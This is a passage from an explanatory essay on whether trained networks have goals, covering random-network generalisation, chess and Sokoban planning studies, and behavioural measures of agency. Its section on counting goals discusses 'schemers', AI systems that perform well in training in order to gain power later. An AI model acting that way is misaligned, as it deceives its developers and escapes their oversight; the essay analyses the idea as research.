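| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As data increase, the accuracy gap between trained and randomly drawn networks narrows from 30 percentage points to 13.5 for digits, and from 27 to 9 for clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and the network's design matters more as data accumulate. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. For digits, the typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment therefore shows that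 random networks improve a great deal with data, but only partly supports the claim that they catch up with trained ones. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that, in a simplified kind of network, redrawing generalises better as the network gets deeper, but finds that it generalises worse as the network gets wider. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) finds that, among the solutions that fit a small dataset, those learned from that dataset take up the most volume, although solutions learned from more data generalise better. A random draw is therefore likely to produce a solution from a large volume, but that solution may not be the one that works best.

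Gradient descent therefore does more than sample, at least in the small networks where researchers can check. The volume of parameter space that a solution occupies still affects how likely gradient descent is to find it. Researchers can measure the selection in bits by estimating how often a randomly drawn network would behave like the trained one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) does this for a small language model.

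### Counting the goals that fit

The volume dispute matters for goals because training data rarely determine which goals a system has. A system with aims of its own may behave in training exactly like one that wants to help its users, as in deceptive alignment. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later.

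Carlsmith's counting argument starts from the number of goals that could lead to good performance. A system that performs well because it cares about the task needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well would serve nearly all of them. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in the looser claim that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, and that the possibility deserves serious weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

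Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. The random networks above generalised without any gradient descent. The typical one that fitted 600 training images got 75% of the unseen digits right. If every way of labelling those digits were equally likely, it would have got about 10% right, since there are ten digits. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a general planner with a separate slot for any goal, and without such a slot there is no obvious list of goals to count.

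Their reply defeats a count that gives every function or goal equal weight, but not one that weights each by how likely training is to produce it. Suppose, for example, that one helpful goal has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and that there are 2⁶⁰ scheming goals. Schemers are about 1,000 times as likely as the helpful system if each scheming goal has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, but only about a thousandth as likely if each has a weight of 2⁻¹⁷⁰. Nobody knows the real weights. Success at recognising digits shows that the weighting favours simple functions, but not whether a helpful goal is simple enough to outweigh all the scheming ones combined.

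Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a more explicit account in its behavioural selection model, which treats a trained system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", internal computations that influence what the system does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Several kinds of motivation can gain a lot of influence this way, including a desire for reward itself, scheming for some later end, and a jumble of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. The motives the developers intended may gain slightly less influence wherever the reward favours something they didn't intend.

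This has the same structure as natural selection among fixed types. In both, each pattern has a prior weight, which is multiplied by how well its behaviour does. Given enough training, selection can remove a pattern that does even slightly worse than the others. But if a reward-seeker and a schemer always behave alike in training, no amount of training changes the ratio of their weights, just as conditioning the loaded die on a five or a six left fives four times as likely as sixes. That ratio comes entirely from the prior, which depends on the network's design, earlier training and which patterns are easy to learn.

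Carlsmith's strict count assumes that prior weight is spread fairly evenly over goals, while his looser version assumes only that schemers have more than a very small share of it. Belrose and Pope assume that what we know about how networks generalise is a better guide than any list of goals. Redwood's model leaves the prior open, so it can't by itself predict which motive will emerge when several fit training equally well. None of these positions requires gradient descent to have a goal. They differ over the goals of the systems it produces, and good behaviour in training can't settle that when the rival motives would produce the same behaviour. One would have to look inside the system or observe it in a situation where the motives lead to different actions.

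## Chess and Sokoban programs with and without search

Researchers have looked inside several networks that play games, where the rules are simple and success is easy to measure. Some strong chess programs try out sequences of moves before choosing one, while others use a network that has learned to go straight from a position to a move. Both kinds win games, so comparing them tests whether having a goal depends on what happens inside a system or only on what it achieves.

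### Search as the mark of an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser solely by its internal workings. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective, and if it represents that objective explicitly. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition because it runs no algorithm, even though its designer searched for a shape that would hold water in.

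Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta") and call the objective of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify this objective, and it only has to produce good scores during training.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Its training scores would be the same whether it searched for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a network that searches for red things would skilfully navigate to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the objective that an observer would infer from behaviour. Every system has an inferred objective, even a brick, but the brick's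 merely describes what it does.

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a similar distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out which action scores best each time it acts. An amortised optimiser applies a mapping it learned earlier, like the language model that produces a high-reward response in a single pass. In a summary titled *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer says that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. One difference is that a mesa-optimiser has to come out of training, whereas a programmer can write a direct optimiser by hand.

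### One move with search and one without

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White can force checkmate. White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4.

A traditional engine such as Stockfish solves this by minimax search. It lists White's moves, Black's replies to each, and White's next moves. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, keeping the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is. The rook move wins, so the position just before it counts as a win for White. Black has no other reply to the knight move, so that move counts as a win too, and the engine plays it. With 35 legal moves at every turn, there are about 43,000 sequences of three moves and 1.8 billion of six, so engines skip sequences that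 can't affect the choice.

DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, use a network to decide which sequences to examine. The network gives each move a prior probability P and estimates the result of each position the search reaches, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A common rule is to visit next the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result found for that move so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. The program finally plays the move with the most visits.

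Suppose c is 1 and only two moves matter. A quiet move has a prior of 40% and an average result of 0.1. The knight move has a prior of 5%, and after one visit its result is −0.3 because White has given up a piece. The search will return to the knight move only after about 290 visits in total. If the knight move's prior were 20%, the search would return to it after about 23. Further visits can then reach the checkmate and raise the move's average.

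A good prior greatly reduces the amount of search a program needs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish without losing a game while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Leela's network can also play without the search. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and its 15 layers update these lists by passing information between squares. The network uses the lists for the squares where a move starts and ends to give that move a probability, and it plays the most probable move. It does the same amount of calculation for every position, and no program outside the network tries out moves and evaluates the results.

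Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move this network would favour if it stopped at each layer. In a puzzle with a similar knight sacrifice, it would favour queen moves and then captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. Only the final output favours the sacrifice. This looks more like a series of increasingly sophisticated habits than a search through sequences of moves.

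But the network learned its move probabilities from search. Leela's full program plays training games against itself, and training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of search visits each move received. The network therefore learns to predict the outcome of the search, which makes later searches more efficient. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" describes programs of this type as hybrids.

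### How strong a program can be without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games. Stockfish 16 had estimated the value of positions and moves in these games, giving 15 billion data points. Without a tree search, the resulting program reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level and say that the network imitates Stockfish remarkably well but not perfectly.

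*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) doubts the description "grandmaster", because the same program was rated 2299 in a tournament against other engines. On a single scale, a player rated 596 points above another should score about 97% against them, so the program's rating means little unless the opponents are named. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, but on yet another scale.

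The program also explicitly compares the positions one move ahead, predicting a value for each and choosing the best. On a literal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even this one-move search would make it an optimiser. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict the move directly, without this comparison. The difference between the two designs seems too small to determine whether a program has a goal.

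*Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that learning to copy a search's moves is poor preparation for playing without search. For example, a search may recommend a sacrifice because it has found the moves that follow. A player who copies the sacrifice but can't find those moves loses a piece, and would have done better with a quieter move.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

A network that makes a single pass might still work out later moves during that pass. A commenter on Millidge's distinction warned that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, so the lack of loops doesn't rule out a search inside such a network.

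Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's chess network for look-ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

For each puzzle they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's top-ranked move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. A large effect on the output means that the square held information the network used. Doing this at layer 10 for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The square where the first move lands and the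 square they had changed also mattered, as one would expect. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They also blocked particular connections. In one of the network's attention heads, components that pass information between squares, a single number controls how much the first move's landing square receives from the third's. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from passing on information from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe, a simple model they trained to read information from the network's internal numbers, identified the third move 92% of the time.

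The other experiments show that Leela uses information about later moves, which a probe alone couldn't establish because it could pick up information that the network ignores. They don't show that Leela searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They also chose difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so the results don't measure how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence of look-ahead up to seven moves and of several possible sequences being represented, but both varied widely between positions. Representing several sequences is closer to a search, though the definition also requires choosing between them by a score.

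### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. DRC, a network trained to play Sokoban, has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They used probes to detect, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. These directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they turned out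 to be blocked.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's internal numbers to represent the long route. The table gives the share of levels the network completed by the long route, with edits in random directions for comparison.

| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
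|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits worked much better than random ones, so the network does act on its plans. But the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, and the results of the random edits varied widely.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Their edits sent a box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time on average, and in at least one suitable alternative direction 82.5% of the time.

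They also found that the network often walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step costs it reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early circles and raises the success rate by 4.7%. A system that only reacted to the current position would gain nothing from seeing it again, so this is good evidence that the network uses the extra steps to work out its plan.

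Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They couldn't find a value for each plan inside the Sokoban network they studied, and suggested, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense.

A later study of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), reports that the network stores routes in "path channels", each of which marks the squares where a box or the player will move in a certain direction. The weights extend these routes a little at a time. When a route reaches a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which lets another route grow. When two routes compete, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%,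 compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent. The network's method resembles a search, because it extends, abandons and chooses between partial routes, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective. The training reward favours short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually settles on a short route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of the signals to a value function and acknowledge several differences. The evidence that the network plans is strong, but whether it is a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicitly it has to represent an objective.

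### Positions unlike those in training

Those who define optimisation by internal search can argue that the internal process matters because two networks that behave alike in training may behave differently elsewhere, as in the maze with blue doors. A network that searches should cope well with unfamiliar positions if its model of the game remains accurate, and may do things it never did in training, while one that only reacts should fall back on the responses it learned in training.

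The rival view, that robust success is enough for a system to count as goal-directed, fits Flint's definition, which requires only that a system reach its target despite disturbances. A chess player who loses to Ruoss and colleagues' program gains nothing from learning that it hardly searches. On this view, we should expect the program to keep succeeding across the range of positions in which people have tested it, whatever produces that success, but we have no basis for predictions beyond that range. Hubinger and colleagues partly allow for this view, saying in a footnote that they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

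Sandmann and colleagues provide a test with "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network favours the correct move but the final output doesn't. They found 8,648 such puzzles, 87.3% of which involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working as usual. The network could also find the follow-up moves, since Sandmann and colleagues included only puzzles in which it gave each later winning move a probability above 50%. The problem of copying a sacrifice without understanding it therefore doesn't explain these failures.

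Sandmann and colleagues propose that a learned preference for safe play explains the forgotten puzzles. When they adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. They think the forgotten positions probably never came up in training, because Leela's search would have placed 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and training on those positions would have taught the network to play it.

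This result fits neither view well. The network looks ahead, but in unfamiliar positions a habit can override what it finds, so look-ahead doesn't guarantee the behaviour that a search would produce. The failures involve many sacrifices, a pattern that can't be seen from the network's overall success rate of 88.6% on the general set. The full program, which adds an explicit search, finds the forgotten solutions given enough time.

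The Sokoban network trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and its planning extends only partly to larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage with one that accepts other sizes, then tested it on a collection of levels that other people had designed. It solved 45% of those within the original size, but only 13% of those larger in both directions. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however long it had to compute. An ordinary search program has no such limit if it has enough time and memory.

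The later study fixed this weakness, which lay in how far a route could spread, by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network could then solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. The fix relied on the study's analysis of the weights, because a success rate could not have shown where to make the change.

Robust success therefore seems enough reason to describe a program as pursuing a goal in the positions where people have tested it. Predicting what it will do in other positions requires knowing whether it searches and whether the search decides the move. A minimax engine searches and plays the move its search selects, so reversing the sign of its scores would make it try to lose. Reversing the value estimates in Leela's full program would redirect its search too, but its policy network would still favour good moves, and the search might need hundreds of visits before it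 gave much weight to a losing move with a low prior.

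## A mouse in a grid: inferring goals from behaviour

People often can't look inside a system or understand what they find there, so several definitions of goal-directedness rely on what a system does, or on what it would do if circumstances changed. They are easiest to compare on a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves one square. If it nearly always moves towards the cheese, most people would say it wants the cheese, but the definitions disagree about what justifies saying so.

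### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we may credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He calls this the intentional stance. In the physical stance, we instead predict behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics predicts the path of a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits a computer that plays a board game much better. For example, the network that proposes moves in DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, plays well even without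 a search. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Expected utility theory seems to offer a stricter test. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a maximiser of expected utility takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility. According to coherence arguments, anything that departs from this rule makes an avoidable mistake, because another strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Some people have inferred from this that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed.

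AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, one such function, U(h, a), is 1 if the system would take action a after history h (everything that has happened so far) and 0 otherwise. The system then gets the highest possible score at every step. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, which perfectly maximises twitching but is hardly goal-directed. A mouse that always turns left likewise maximises left turns, and a mouse that moves at random maximises a function that rates everything equally.

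The construction works because this utility function can depend on whole histories, including the system's own actions. A utility function that depends only on the world's state at one moment is harder to satisfy by accident. But Shah points out that such functions can't express everything people care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility function would take that form.

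*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Such a force probably exists when training scores a system on outcomes, since a system that runs in circles will score badly. But in that case the force comes partly from the training, not from the theorems alone. Maximising some utility function isn't enough to show that a system has a goal, so the definitions that follow add a requirement, such as that the utility function should help to predict what the system does.

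### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal together with how often it fails to take the best action for that goal. An observer who starts with even odds then uses Bayes' theorem:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Each term on the right averages over many specific agents or devices.

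In a simplified version for the mouse, the agents all want the cheese but go the wrong way with some unknown probability, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Half the weight on devices goes to one that tosses a fair coin. The other half goes to devices with a separate habit for each position of the cheese, with every strength of habit equally likely. The observer watches 100 moves, 50 with the cheese on each side.

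If every move is towards the cheese, the probability of this record is 1/101 if the mouse is an agent and 1/51 × 1/51 if it is a device with habits. The second figure is lower because a single goal explains the moves on both sides, while habits have to be specified separately for each side. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 98%. If it goes towards the cheese only half the time on each side, the probability is 19%.

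The probability that the random mouse is an agent depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. Without the coin-tossing device, it would be 80%, because an agent that errs half the time also acts at random and is a simpler explanation than two separate habits that both happen to be random.

Orseau and colleagues tested their own version on an object moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons, where each possible goal was to reach a particular balloon. Devices reacted to their last move and to whatever was in front of them. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, while one that went straight to a balloon was an agent at odds of about 940 to 1. An object that took 66 steps when 36 were enough still counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach. One that headed for a balloon and then turned towards another looked like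 a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but like an agent if they could occasionally switch goals. An object that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device.

### Changing the ice under the mouse

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider. In the grid, a wind-up toy that always goes right reaches the cheese every time as long as the cheese is always on the right. They also point out that when only a few behaviours are possible, a goal can't describe them much more briefly than a list could.

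They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) later based its definition of "functional agency" on this idea.

The mouse in *Discovering Agents* doesn't see the cheese before it moves, and it stands on ice. It reaches the square it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

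0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time. Going left now has the 0.70 chance. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will switch to going left, so it is an agent. The wind-up toy will keep going right.

Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the cheese appears equally often wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to the location of the cheese too. This last experiment rules out systems that change regardless of the effects, such as ice melting in warmer weather.

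Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. Agents must respond perfectly to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make any change and let the agents find out about it.

Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would still switch the device on in cold rooms if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Likewise, a network that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

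### How well a goal predicts the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal procedure depends on which variables the modeller labels as "mechanisms", so the same mouse can count as an agent in one diagram but not in another diagram of the same situation. They also want to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no property. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing uniformly at random.

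Take the original mouse, which sees the cheese and doesn't slip, and let the utility be 1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. A pursuer of cheese may be skilful or clumsy, so MEG considers every level of skill. At each level it assumes the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. Such a pursuer chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). This is the formula that ran from sampling to maximising, with all options equally likely at the start. The pursuer therefore goes towards the cheese with probability

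r = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese a fraction s of the time. The pursuer model assigns an average log probability of s·ln r + (1 − s)·ln(1 − r) to its moves, and a uniform guess assigns −ln 2. The model's advantage is

ln 2 + s·ln r + (1 − s)·ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression in r is s/r − (1 − s)/(1 − r), which is zero when r = s. The best pursuer therefore has the same success rate as the mouse, and

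MEG = ln 2 + s·ln s + (1 − s)·ln(1 − s).

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 1 |

Choosing the best β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β stayed at 1, the perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed when we valued the cheese at 2 and its absence at −2 instead of 1 and −1. With MEG, the best β halves and the score stays the same.

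The last row is correct, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as unlikely to do so by accident as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

MEG addresses Shah's objection by requiring the observer to state which variables the goal is about. If the only variable is whether the mouse finds the cheese, the observer effectively has three utility functions to try: liking cheese, disliking it and being indifferent. None of them does better than chance at predicting the mouse that always turns left, so that mouse scores zero. If the observer instead allows goals about which square the mouse ends up in, the same mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. The objection therefore still applies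 if the observer chooses the variables badly.

They also prove two results about causes and effects. A system scores zero for any utility it can't influence. And if the mouse's choice affects its winter survival only through the cheese, the mouse must be at least as goal-directed towards cheese as towards survival. This helps an observer who can't wait until spring, because a goal about the distant future will show up in the nearer events the system must use to achieve it.

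### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the cliff. It gets 10 points in the goal square and loses 10 on the cliff and 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, they mixed varying amounts of random movement into a good policy. As the random share rose from 10% to 90%, the MEG score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to about 0.01. In the other, they kept the policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal. They measured MEG for the true reward and searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

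| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the decline in the middle column to the fact that more policies do well on an easier task, which makes doing well weaker evidence of trying. This explanation fits the first three rows but not the slight rise in the fourth. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. In the first row, the search found a utility function that predicted the agent less well than the true reward did. This shows that the search can miss the best function, so its scores are only lower bounds.

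MEG falls sharply, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10% random movement. This is probably because a system pursuing the goal imperfectly would rarely make mistakes where they do the most harm, such as beside the cliff, while random moves are as common there as anywhere else. MEG therefore measures both how often a system succeeds and whether its mistakes are the kind a goal-pursuing system would make.

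MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. Computing MEG requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large problems. A low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables. MEG also describes behaviour in the situations that actually arise, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. The wind-up toy that always goes right scores 0.69 for cheese in a grid where the cheese is always on the right, and zero in a grid where the cheese is on the left half the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate changes of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from such coincidences.

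### Resetting a random mouse

Now suppose the mouse is in a very small Outcome Pump. It tosses a coin to choose its direction, and a machine restores the grid to its starting state whenever the mouse misses the cheese. The mouse remembers nothing of the failed attempts. It needs two attempts on average, and its final move always reaches the cheese.

| Definition | The mouse alone (all its moves) | The mouse with the resets (surviving moves) |
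|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility function | yes | yes |
| Agent-or-device test, 100 successes | 15% likely to be an agent | 98% likely to be an agent |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | no | yes |
| MEG for cheese | 0 | 0.69 nats |

The agent-or-device figure in the first column is for an observer with a log of 200 moves, half of them misses. Without the log, an observer sees 100 successes out of 100, as with the perfect mouse. If the machine fails to reset one miss in nine, 90% of the remaining moves reach the cheese, and MEG falls to 0.37.

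To apply the causal definition, we put the mouse back on the ice and hide the cheese. The coin still sends the mouse left or right equally often, whatever we do to the ice, so the mouse alone isn't an agent. But 70% of the surviving moves are to the right with the original ice, and only 30% are after we reverse it. The mouse and the machine together adapt to the change, and they stop adapting if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese.

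But the same adaptation appears if we replace the mouse with the wind-up toy, which always tries to go right. With the cheese usually on the right, the toy slips in only about 4% of the surviving runs. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the toy slips in 75% of them. By the causal test, the slipping would now count as the decision, even though we wouldn't call the ice an agent. Any chance event before the test can play this role, as the gas main did in the burning building.

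The answer changes again if we widen the boundary to include the machine's builder. Suppose the builder set the machine to accept any run that ends in the right-hand square, because the cheese was usually there. If the cheese moves, the machine still delivers the mouse to that square, so the mouse with its resets is an agent that pursues the right-hand square. But if the builder would have changed the test on learning that the cheese had moved, the builder, machine and mouse together are an agent that pursues cheese.

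MEG is closely related to the amount of selection. If one of 1,000 squares holds the cheese, the surviving moves score ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which equals the 10 bits of selection that the resets apply. MEG therefore doesn't distinguish a pursuer from a filter, and wasn't designed to. The two measures differ when the starting probabilities are uneven, because MEG always compares behaviour with a uniform guess. Conditioning the loaded die on a five or a six takes 3.3 bits of selection, but the results score only 1.6 bits of MEG, because a fair die would show a five or a six one time in three.

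### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude from difficulties like these that we can measure agency only relative to a reference frame. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Each part of this definition requires the observer to make a choice.

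Where a system's boundary lies can depend on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick may or may not count as part of the person wielding it. In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the model contains. Goals are also open to interpretation, since we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C as wanting 20 °C, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. The same is true of adaptation. A mouse that follows the rule "go to the cheese" adapts in the sense that its moves depend on where the cheese is, but the rule never changes.

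Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They admit that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems with MEG, and argues that it is hard to define what counts as a goal when looking for one inside a system. It recommends simulating groups of interacting agents to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges.

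The examples better support the claim that agency is relative to a frame than the claim that it is arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame, but two observers who know each other's frames can agree on every measurement. Similarly, one can say without contradiction that the random mouse is not an agent and that the random mouse with its resets is one, because these are different systems. A badly chosen boundary also leads to false predictions. Someone who sees only the surviving moves and concludes that the mouse itself wants cheese will expect it to keep succeeding after the resets stop, and will be wrong half the time. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard the broken thermostat has no goal worth mentioning, because saying that it wants 20 °C adds no predictions to saying that it always outputs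 20 °C.

Orseau and colleagues argue that an observer's initial bias matters less as the record of behaviour grows. In the simplified mouse test, a sceptic who starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the mouse is an agent would reach even odds after about 2,000 perfect moves.

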